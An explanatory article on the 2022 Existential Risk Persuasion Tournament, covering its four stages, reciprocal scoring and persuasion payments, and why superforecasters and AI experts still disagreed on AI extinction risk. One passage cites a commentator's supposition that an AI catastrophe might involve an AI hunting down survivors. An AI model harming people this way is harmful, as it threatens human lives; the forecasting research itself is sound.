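# The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its failure to change minds on AI risk

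## Why forecasters and risk experts were brought together in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people estimated and then debated the chances that artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity or all of it. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The other half were experts, typically people who worked on these dangers in universities, research laboratories and think tanks. The organizer was the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

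Participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Clancy (2023), *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Few still changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the gap between superforecasters and experts, in percentage points, was widest on AI. The AI experts ended at a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters ended at 0.38%. Karger discusses these figures in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

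The XPT defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive. "Extinction" meant the end of humanity or a fall in its number below 5,000, so a disaster that left 10,000 survivors would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

The group figures are medians. A median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order. If five forecasters give 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%, the median is 0.4%, while the average is 4.7%, because one very worried person pulls it up. A low group median is therefore compatible with a few members who are badly frightened. Odds, as forecasters in this field use the word, restate a percentage as one chance in some number: 0.1% is 1 in 1,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 263. (A bookmaker would quote the 0.1% as 999 to 1 against.)

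### What superforecasters had proved, and over what range

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in tournaments where five university teams tried to predict world events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), by project members Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the project gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers and won by a wide margin every year. At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work together in elite teams.

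IARPA measured success with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 for an outcome that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible. The rule is "strictly proper", so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

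Finishing in the top 2% of a contest does not prove skill, because luck alone would put some people there. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the superforecasters were highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If they had reached the top by luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found similar evidence for ordinary participants in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. They selected the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed and followed both groups through the remaining 174. The difference between the groups persisted for two years and averaged more than half a standard deviation. Special treatment cannot account for it, because the analysis excluded the elite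 teams.

This is good evidence of skill, but only on short-term questions. In the first two years the project's questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and the longest for 418. One was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, and another was whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November 2011. A question posed in 2022 about the year 2100 has a horizon about 260 times as long as that average.

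Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to elicit forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, whereas the XPT asked people to choose between numbers such as 0.1% and 1%. In the Good Judgment Project, the habit that best predicted accuracy was frequently updating forecasts as news came in. XPT participants had less opportunity to do this, because little news relevant to the end of the century arrives during five months of debate.

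None of this is a reason to trust the experts by default. In 1988 Tetlock asked professionals to forecast political events up to five years ahead, such as whether Gorbachev would fall to a coup. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance, as Mellers and colleagues recount in the 2015 study. Those professionals studied politics, not AI, and knowing a technology may help more with forecasting than knowing a regime. But neither the experts nor the superforecasters came to the XPT with a proven record on the most important questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

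### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast in the usual way

Ordinary forecasting tournaments work because forecasters find out how they scored soon enough to learn from it and collect their reward. Feedback on a forecast for 2100 will come decades too late for anyone to learn from it, and most of the people who made the forecast will be dead by then.

Extinction forecasts pose a further problem that waiting longer would not solve, because forecasters can be paid only if people survive. A forecaster who cared only about money should therefore put the chance of extinction at 0%, whatever they believed, and the same is true in a betting market. The Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters can be paid whether or not extinction occurs.

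Even humanity's survival to 2101 would do little to show which forecast about AI was better, because one gave survival a 97% chance and the other 99.6%. A forecaster who put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% would get a Brier score of 0.0018, and one who put it at 0.38% would get 0.00003, on a scale that runs to 2. In the Good Judgment Project, the average participant scored 0.30, while someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53, a difference large enough for researchers to learn from.

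### The proposal of March 2022

Three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, set out what they thought was wrong with existing tournaments and what might replace them. They described a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions about next year resolve cleanly but have a debatable bearing on human survival, while nobody can resolve questions about survival itself in time to act. The paper opens with an imagined great-power war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. Conventional tournaments could track the probabilities of events that might lead to such a war, but they gave forecasters no particular reason to find the right early warnings or explain them to anyone.

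Karger and his co-authors list ten obstacles. Some are practical, such as how to mix generalists with specialists and how to keep busy people working for months. Others concern judgment. For these, they recommend that participants practice working with probabilities below 1%, because it would be risky to ask even experienced professionals to do so without preparation.

Karger and colleagues' main remedy is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. An answer about 2100 can then be scored within days. They call this a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of real outcomes, and ask readers to treat it cautiously. They concede that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth, since two teams can predict each other perfectly and share the same mistake. They projected that such forecasts would lose accuracy more slowly over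 long horizons than direct forecasts do, but wrote that no one yet knew how quickly accuracy would decline.

The paper also proposes choosing short-run questions whose answers would shift people's estimates of the long-run danger and bring those estimates closer together. It measures this with an "evidence ratio", which is the difference between the average forecast if an event happens and the average forecast if it does not, divided by the typical spread of opinion in each case. Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI disaster at 20% on average if machines pass some test by 2030 and at 5% if they fail it, and individual answers scatter by about 5 points either way. The ratio is then about 15 / 5 = 3. It is close to zero for whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, the paper's example of a useless question.

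What gave the XPT its character was the third remedy, a "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament". Numbers without reasons persuade few people, the authors argue, and accuracy does not reveal whether the reasons were good, because a forecaster can be right by accident. So teams should try to move each other's forecasts with written explanations, and should earn credit only for moving them in the right direction. In symbols, if a reader's forecast is p before reading and p + Δ afterwards, and y is 1 or 0 according to what happens, the explanation earns

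(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

averaged over everyone who read it. An explanation that lifts a reader from 40% to 60% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if the event occurs, and loses the same amount if it does not. The aim was to reward people who teach and to penalize those who merely win arguments.

The formula requires the outcome, y, which nobody yet knows for extinction by 2100. On the long-run questions, a tournament's organizers can see that an argument changed someone's forecast, but they can judge whether the change was an improvement only by using the silver standard or the short-run questions asked alongside. This weakness was there from the start, and it affects how much the XPT would have proved if more participants had changed their minds.

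### Earlier estimates of AI risk and the hope of agreement

Before 2022, most estimates of AI risk each reflected one person's judgment. The best known came from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the total existential risk over the coming century at about 1 in 6. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about 10 percentage points of that to AI. Ord gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and nuclear war 1 in 1,000. Joseph Carlsmith, also a philosopher, published a report in 2021 that broke the argument about power-seeking AI into premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He arrived at roughly 5% by 2070 and later raised this to more than 10%. These figures are not directly comparable with the XPT's. An existential catastrophe in this literature includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent loss of control over the future, so its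 probability should be higher than that of extinction alone.

Karger has said that Ord's book helped prompt the tournament. He and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021, when the COVID-19 pandemic was fresh and some people were claiming to have foreseen it. They looked for a systematic survey of long-term risks but found only studies of single dangers, a set of forecasts jotted down quickly at a conference, and individual opinions in papers and blogs. Many readers cited Ord's table, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that its numbers came from one man without deep knowledge of each field.

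The earlier sources also used "AI risk" to mean different things, from annoyance to the death of everyone. Rodriguez remarks in the same conversation that a person who calls the risk "high" might mean 2% or 40%. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to about three pages. Karger thought agreement required a common definition, because people who start from different ones can hardly even disagree properly. He thought a common definition gave "at least" some hope of bringing them together.

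*The Extinction Tournament*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, explains why the two groups were expected to converge, as an outside commentator understood it. Experts know the subject and superforecasters know how to turn knowledge into probabilities, so if each group shares what the other lacks, both should end near a good answer. The Good Judgment Project offered some support for this. Its teams shared articles, argued about evidence and beat people who worked alone. In data from the first two years, accuracy correlated more strongly with team membership (0.30) than with training in probability (0.17).

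Those teams provide weaker support than they seem to, because they argued about events that would soon either happen or not, and the organizers recalculated the scores every time a question closed. A member who had been confidently wrong about Greek debt found out within months, and so did the rest of the team. Participants debating AI in 2100 would get no such feedback, so one who thought the other side badly mistaken could go on thinking so without any measurable loss of accuracy.

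Besides seeking agreement, the organizers had two aims that did not require anyone to change their mind. Congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume that the risk from AI is large enough to matter, and Karger wanted that assumption written down as numbers that others could dispute. He compares the project to the surveys of professional economists that have tracked expectations of US inflation and growth since the 1960s. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned to compare participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050 as the answers came in, to learn whether people who are right about the near future tend to be right further ahead.

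## The stages of the tournament and what participants were paid for

Participants in the XPT argued in writing on an online platform, posting when they had time. Over about four months, the organizers took everyone through four stages, asking at each one for probabilities and the reasons behind them.

In the first stage, participants worked alone. They gave and explained their initial forecasts before they could see anyone else's, so these forecasts are the best record of what each person believed at the start of the tournament.

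In the second stage, the organizers grouped superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Team members discussed the questions and could then revise their own forecasts or answer a few more questions. Karger says in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that each expert team drew members from all of the tournament's subjects, so an AI researcher might have discussed AI with specialists in pandemics or nuclear weapons.

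The two groups first argued with each other in the third stage, when the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. The mixed teams debated the questions again, but each member then submitted an individual forecast, so teams did not have to agree. In the fourth stage, every team read the other teams' forecasts and discussions, and participants could revise their own forecasts one last time. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI's introduction to its findings.

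Teams also wrote rationales summarizing the arguments behind their members' forecasts. In a retrospective written with FRI, Avital Morris reports that the tournament produced more than five million words, or roughly 30,000 for each of the 169 participants. Morris writes that before the tournament, FRI expected these arguments to bring the two groups to similar probabilities.

Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so it is hard to tell why estimates changed between them. If an expert lowered an estimate in the third stage, the cause may have been the superforecasters' arguments, another month of thinking, or something in the news. A comparison group that went on revising alone would have helped to separate these causes. The second stage may also have made the third more difficult, because by the time the two sides met, each had already worked through its case among people with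 a similar background.

### What they had to forecast

The 59 questions fell into two sets. Everyone had to answer the core questions, which asked how likely each danger was to cause a catastrophe or extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and was free to answer more, and some answered them all. The core set had 14 questions if the totals of 59 and 45 count questions in the same way.

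The "shorter-run" questions varied widely. One was how much developers would spend on computing for the largest single AI experiment by 2024, and another was when an AI system would have written at least three New York Times bestsellers with minimal human help. Others concerned a much longer period, such as whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The pandemic questions, which Clancy reproduces in the 2024 version of his report, were whether an engineered pathogen, and separately a natural one, would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

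The organizers wanted to use the near-term questions to identify accurate forecasters and possibly to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the long-run risk. But the 169 participants were spread over many questions and added forecasts as the months went by, so too few gave both an early and a late answer to the same shorter-run question for the organizers to measure whether opinions had changed. Karger calls this a flaw of the project. The evidence on who changed their mind therefore comes from the core questions.

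### Pay for taking part and for being right by 2030

In the spring of 2022, Tetlock's research team advertised total pay of $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours of work a week over 12 to 16 weeks. The lowest sum for the minimum 36 to 48 hours would have been $42 to $56 an hour. The team also promised $2,000 each to ten applicants, with better odds for those whose answers to the forecasting questions on the application form proved accurate.

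To reward accuracy itself, the organizers held part of their grant in escrow to pay out as bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They scored the forecasts for these bonuses with a proper scoring rule, as in earlier tournaments, but participants had to wait up to eight years for the money. The bonuses did not depend on what other participants thought.

Morris writes that experts and superforecasters often gave similar answers to the short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. A participant could therefore earn the same accuracy bonus for 2030 with either view of AI in 2100. The bonus could also have encouraged more careful estimates for 2100 if people who feared AI in the long run had expected different things to happen soon.

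### Why the extinction estimates earned nothing directly

Few people would change their behavior for $10 payable in 2100, as Karger remarked to Rodriguez. So on the long-run questions about existential risk, participants first gave their own estimates, which earned no money, and were then paid for predicting what the superforecasters, and then the experts in the relevant field, would say.

Participants earned nothing for the answers behind the figures that people usually quote from the XPT, including the 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI. Clancy treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for the risks he studies, partly because participants had a financial reason to perform well. That is correct for the near-term questions. For participants' own estimates of extinction by 2100, the financial reason was indirect at best, since working hard to predict the other forecasters might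 also have improved their own views.

Karger gave two reasons for also asking participants for their own, unpaid forecasts. First, these can be compared with the answers from earlier studies of existential risk, which asked experts what they thought. Second, the paid predictions depend heavily on whose opinion people have to predict. Someone guessing what a random New Yorker would say about a complicated question might sensibly answer 50%, whatever they believed.

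### How reciprocal scoring works

The method behind the two paid predictions comes from Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate, and asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. Closer predictions earn more. In the version that the authors used for a tournament on COVID-19, the prize fell in a straight line with the average squared error. In symbols, a forecaster receives

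prize = a − b × average of (f − m)²

where f is the forecaster's number on a question, m is the other group's median on the same question, and the average runs over all the questions. The organizer chooses a, the full prize, and b, the rate at which errors reduce it.

This formula doesn't use the true answer, so the reason to expect honest estimates is what each forecaster expects the others to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

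Karger and his co-authors illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a large prize if all three give the same number. A lazy answer is zero, a quick internet search suggests 100 million, and serious modeling gives 500 million. They could win by all saying zero or all saying 100 million, and once everyone expects one of these answers, nobody gains by being the only one to give a different number.

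A few added assumptions rule out the lazy solutions. Anna always does the serious work, and the others know that at least one such person is in the game. The prize is large enough to justify the effort. Everyone believes that people who research the question carefully will arrive at the same answer, which economists call a common prior. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna only by doing the research themselves, so 500 million becomes the only stable result.

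The paper also has a more general version, in which forecasters care somewhat about the truth as well as the money. Let θ be the true answer, f a person's forecast, f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts and e the effort that the person puts in. Their satisfaction is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α measures how much they care about being right, π is the size of the prize for being close to the others, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The forecast that maximizes this is a weighted average:

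f = [α × (best guess of the truth) + π × (best guess of the others' average)] / (α + π)

(The paper prints only the numerator, which is correct if the two weights add up to one.) In the model, everyone's research yields an estimate that is noisy but centered on the truth. A forecaster's best guess of the truth is therefore also their best guess of the others' average answer. Because the two terms are equal, the weights don't matter, and the best strategy is to report what one believes. A bigger prize also makes more research worthwhile, so an organizer can use prize money to improve accuracy without ever learning the answer.

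"Reciprocal Scoring: A Method for Forecasting Unanswerable Questions" acknowledges that people could still defeat the method. Friends on opposite teams could coordinate, so the paper recommends keeping team membership anonymous. Someone with private information might also leave it out of a forecast, expecting the other team not to have it. In the paper's example, each forecaster has a 10% chance of finding an article in a little-read language. The chance that everyone on a team of 50 misses it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster on the other team should still use it. That calculation suits facts that anybody might find, but it is less reassuring about an AI researcher's feel for the technology, which a superforecaster is unlikely to pick up by chance.

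### Two tests before the tournament

The authors tested the method twice before the XPT. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. Each person forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as temperatures, oil prices and new COVID-19 cases. The authors randomly divided them into three groups, each with a different way to win a $100 bonus. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes, another competed to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

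| How people could win the bonus | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error across the whole range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, accuracy irrelevant | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Closeness to the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters, closeness to the real outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

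The error columns show the median person's error in each group, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy. Even the lottery group's median is below zero, because a few very bad forecasters raise its average. On the middle forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as payment for real accuracy, and both beat the lottery. The second error column also includes people's estimates of how high or low each quantity might go, which are relevant to extinction because it is an extreme outcome. On that measure, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than payment for real accuracy, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

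Even so, this is decent evidence that people try harder when they have to match a panel of good forecasters. The evidence comes from questions with horizons of less than four weeks, for which participants could look up recent figures. Participants also had good reason to treat the panel as a guide to the truth, because its members forecast better than they did.

The COVID-19 tournament resembled the XPT more closely, since nobody could ever check most of its answers. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die that year under each of 13 policies, including a federal mask mandate, school closures and a three-week stay-at-home order. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days, and the two teams never communicated. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies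 in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings).

Despite that impressive agreement, the forecasters underestimated deaths from the pandemic. Their pooled median for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, about a quarter below the actual figure of nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected 110,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by September 29. The 2020 figure did fall near the upper quarter of their range, so they had allowed for something like it. Later studies support some of their judgments about policies, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters thought the stay-at-home order was the most effective single measure, and several of those studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

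In an anonymous survey, 12 of the 19 hand-picked forecasters who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the difference at about 15% on average. They did so although nobody had told them that the other team saw the matter differently.

### When each side knows that the other disagrees

The XPT's organizers had planned to pair long-run questions with predictions of other people's answers. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues called this "shadowing" and expected participants to complain that they were answering the same question twice. But on AI extinction, the two questions had very different answers. By the last stage, superforecasters had argued with experts on mixed teams and read other teams' discussions, so anyone paying attention knew that AI experts tended to give higher estimates.

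The case for honesty assumes that people expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, and they no longer expect this once they have watched careful people fail to agree. Karger and Monrad's paper discusses a related problem, in which forecasters adjust their answers because they expect the others to be biased. Its remedy is to use only forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has grounds to expect bias. The XPT's organizers could not do this with their experts, whom they had chosen for their knowledge and who had no comparable record. A superforecaster who thought that AI experts exaggerated the danger would have done well to predict an exaggerated number.

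Suppose the organizers had asked for a single number and paid for closeness to the experts' median. Using the weighted average, a superforecaster who believed the risk was 0.38%, expected the experts to say 3%, and cared equally about truth and money would have done best to answer 1.69%. If money counted nine times as much as truth, the best answer would have been 2.74%. A larger prize encourages more careful research when the groups share an outlook, but here it would also have moved the answer further from what the person believed.

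The XPT avoided this by asking for beliefs and predictions separately. A superforecaster could honestly give 0.38% as their own view and 3% as their prediction of the experts' view. The drawback was that the prize no longer gave participants a reason to make the first number accurate.

Superforecasters could be paid for predicting the experts' views without sharing them, as an example with invented sums shows. Suppose a correct prediction of the experts' median earns $100, and the prize falls by $10 for each squared percentage point of error. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% but correctly predicts that the experts' median will be 3% receives the full $100 without changing their own estimate. If they had assumed the experts agreed with them and entered 0.38%, the error would have been 2.62 points, which is 6.86 when squared, and they would have received about $31. If the experts'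 arguments had persuaded them to raise their own estimate to 3%, they would have entered the same 3% prediction and still received $100.

The prediction of one's own group works the same way. A typical superforecaster would enter a number close to their own belief, so the method comes closer here to rewarding honest estimates, as the 2021 paper intended. But a superforecaster who privately put the risk at 5% would still have done best to predict a low median for the other superforecasters.

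The two predictions rewarded attention to other people, which a debate needs. A participant who dismissed the other side without reading what it wrote risked misjudging its position. But participants could learn from AI experts' posted forecasts that the experts said about 3%, and predict that number without understanding the argument behind it. According to Morris, FRI plans later studies in which each side would have to show that it understands the other's main arguments before replying. One way to do this is an "ideological Turing test", in which a person tries to state an opposing view well enough to pass for someone who holds it.

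### Payment for persuasion

The organizers also meant to reward people for improving others' forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the whole four-stage process as an incentive to write persuasive rationales that made other participants more accurate. The rule in the 2022 proposal pays people for reducing their readers' squared error, which works well enough for a question that resolves in 2024.

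The rule would pay very little for winning the argument about AI extinction, which divided the XPT most. Suppose a superforecaster's rationale persuades an expert to lower their forecast of extinction by 2100 from 3% to 0.38%. If humanity survives, the rationale earns 0.03² − 0.0038², or about 0.0009. Moving a reader from 40% to 60% on an event that then happens earns 0.20, more than 200 times as much.

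An organizer who did not want to wait until 2101 for the outcome could score rationales against a group's median instead, as reciprocal scoring does. The same rationale earns about 0.0007 when scored against the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but loses exactly that amount when scored against the experts' 3%, because it moved the reader away from that figure. To know whether the persuasion had done any good, the organizer would first have to decide which group was right, which was the question the two groups were arguing about.

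On AI extinction, participants could reliably earn money by knowing what others thought, but the rules did not reward them for reaching agreement. If an expert who forecast 3% and a superforecaster who forecast 0.38% each knew what both groups thought, they would have earned as much from their predictions as two people who had persuaded each other to accept the same number.

This payment design was reasonable, because a bonus for agreement would have led participants to agree whether or not they were convinced, and nobody could have told the difference afterwards. The XPT paid no such bonus, so participants had no financial motive to misstate their views, whether or not they changed their forecasts. But the payments also did little to get participants to question their own estimates for 2100 if they lacked the time or inclination. For that, participants had to rely on curiosity, professional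 pride and concern about the risk itself.

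## The final estimates and how little they moved

When forecasting closed, the AI experts rated the danger from AI higher than the superforecasters did, for both outcomes and all three dates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
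| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but several of FRI's posts swap these numbers. The mistake appears in Hadshar's introduction, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Hadshar also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

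The groups disagreed about both the size of the danger and its timing. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and the AI experts' is 1 in 5,000, or 200 times higher. For extinction by 2100, the experts' figure is only about eight times higher, but the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points because both groups expected most of the danger to come after 2030. More than nine-tenths of the superforecasters' extinction risk falls after 2050, compared with less than two-thirds of the AI experts'.

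The experts' 3% was not unusual for its time. Hadshar lists an earlier survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom with an estimate of 5% by 2100, and a forecast of 1.9% from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, for an AI failure that kills more than 95% of humanity. The superforecasters' estimate was lower than every comparable one on her list except Fodor's 0.0005% by 2120. These sources use different definitions and dates, so only large differences are meaningful. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between the XPT's two medians, since both groups could be too high or both too low.

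### AI beside the other dangers

Participants made similar forecasts for nuclear war, for natural causes such as asteroids and solar flares, and for all causes together. These are the medians for 2100, from Hadshar's post and Karger's interview:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
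| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.5% | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | about 0 | about 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |

For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that danger. For all causes together, they are all the experts in the tournament.

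The 6% and 1% in the last row are totals for all causes, while the figures for AI are 3% and 0.38%. People sometimes quote the totals as the AI estimates, as Karger does later in the interview when he recalls the AI figures from memory. The mistake is easy to make because the AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was also 6% when the tournament began.

In percentage points, the groups' forecasts differed more on AI than on any other individual danger. As a ratio, they differed nearly as much on extinction from nuclear war, so whatever made the experts more worried was not confined to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes the groups as most similar on nuclear war, but at least for extinction, their forecasts were much closer on natural causes.

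Karger thinks the choice between ratios and percentage points depends on what someone wants to do with the forecasts. Ratios matter for weighing costs against benefits. In a world of eight billion people, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3% means 240 million. The experts' figure would therefore justify spending eight times as much on the same proportional reduction in risk. Percentage points matter to a government that wants to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%. The superforecasters' estimate is already below that limit, but if the AI experts are right, the government would have to cut the risk by more than half.

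The superforecaster medians for biological catastrophe and extinction come from outside the main tournament. FRI's funders worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm, so FRI asked these questions in a one-off survey afterwards, which most participants answered. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. For natural pathogens, the medians were 1% and 0.0018%. Participants didn't debate these answers in teams or revise them, so they are closer to first impressions than the tournament's other forecasts.

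Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%) but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. If the medians were one person's beliefs, that person would expect about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could hunt down survivors.

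The superforecasters and Toby Ord rank AI, nuclear war and natural causes in the same order, but Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs. This contradicts Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between dangers, though not on their absolute size.

Participants forecast total risk separately from the risk from each cause, and the totals do not equal the sums. The superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for total extinction risk. Medians need not add up, even when each person's forecasts do. The difference could also include dangers the tournament did not ask about separately.

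Before the XPT, Karger thought the experts might be more worried than the superforecasters about everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities. The near-identical medians for natural causes persuaded him that the disagreement had another cause. *The Extinction Tournament* finds the same pattern elsewhere in the results. The groups gave similar answers where past data were plentiful, as with global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but disagreed about events that had never happened.

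Natural causes are a fairly weak test of whether temperament shapes forecasts, though, because anyone can look up how often large asteroids have hit the Earth. Where no such record exists, the experts could still be inclined to give high numbers, or the superforecasters low ones.

### From the first forecasts to the last

In the first, private stage, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6.

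All of that narrowing came from the experts. The superforecasters moved away from them, and the gap would have been slightly smaller if the superforecasters had stayed at 0.5%. The change looks much smaller as a ratio, because the experts' figure went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger describes the difference as tenfold both before and after.

The experts still made a substantial change, halving their estimate of the risk from 6% to 3%. But to reach the superforecasters' final estimate, they would have had to divide that 3% by eight.

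It is also uncertain whether the superforecasters' arguments caused the drop. Karger gives medians only for the first and last stages, so we can't tell whether the experts' median fell while they were talking among themselves or after the organizers merged the teams. If most of the drop came before the merger, the superforecasters cannot have caused it. Karger mentions the news as another possible cause, since public attention to AI safety at the time may have reassured some experts. A group's median can also fall without anyone changing their mind if its more worried members stop forecasting.

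The narrowing is statistically significant at the 5% level, but only if each forecast is treated as independent. Karger advises against relying on that result. Teammates read the same comments and replied to each other, so 30 experts who spent months in discussion provide less evidence than 30 who had never met.

The groups also moved closer on extinction from AI by 2050 and, to some extent, on extinction from all causes. On other questions, Karger saw very little convergence and calls persuasion "largely a wash". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, concludes that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion. The word "materially" is needed because the experts' median halved on the question that divided the groups most.

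Medians are a poor guide to how many individuals changed their minds. If one expert goes from 2% to 10% and another goes from 10% to 2%, the median stays the same even though both changed their minds. FRI reported in its announcement that few individuals changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others.

The most active participants seldom changed their estimates. If people had kept their estimates only because they hadn't bothered to read and reply, these participants should have changed theirs the most. This counts against lack of effort as the whole explanation, although someone can write a great deal without encountering the argument that would have changed their mind.

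As part of the money for persuasion, the organizers paid cash prizes to the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. These prizes rewarded helping one's team, which may or may not involve changing anyone's forecast.

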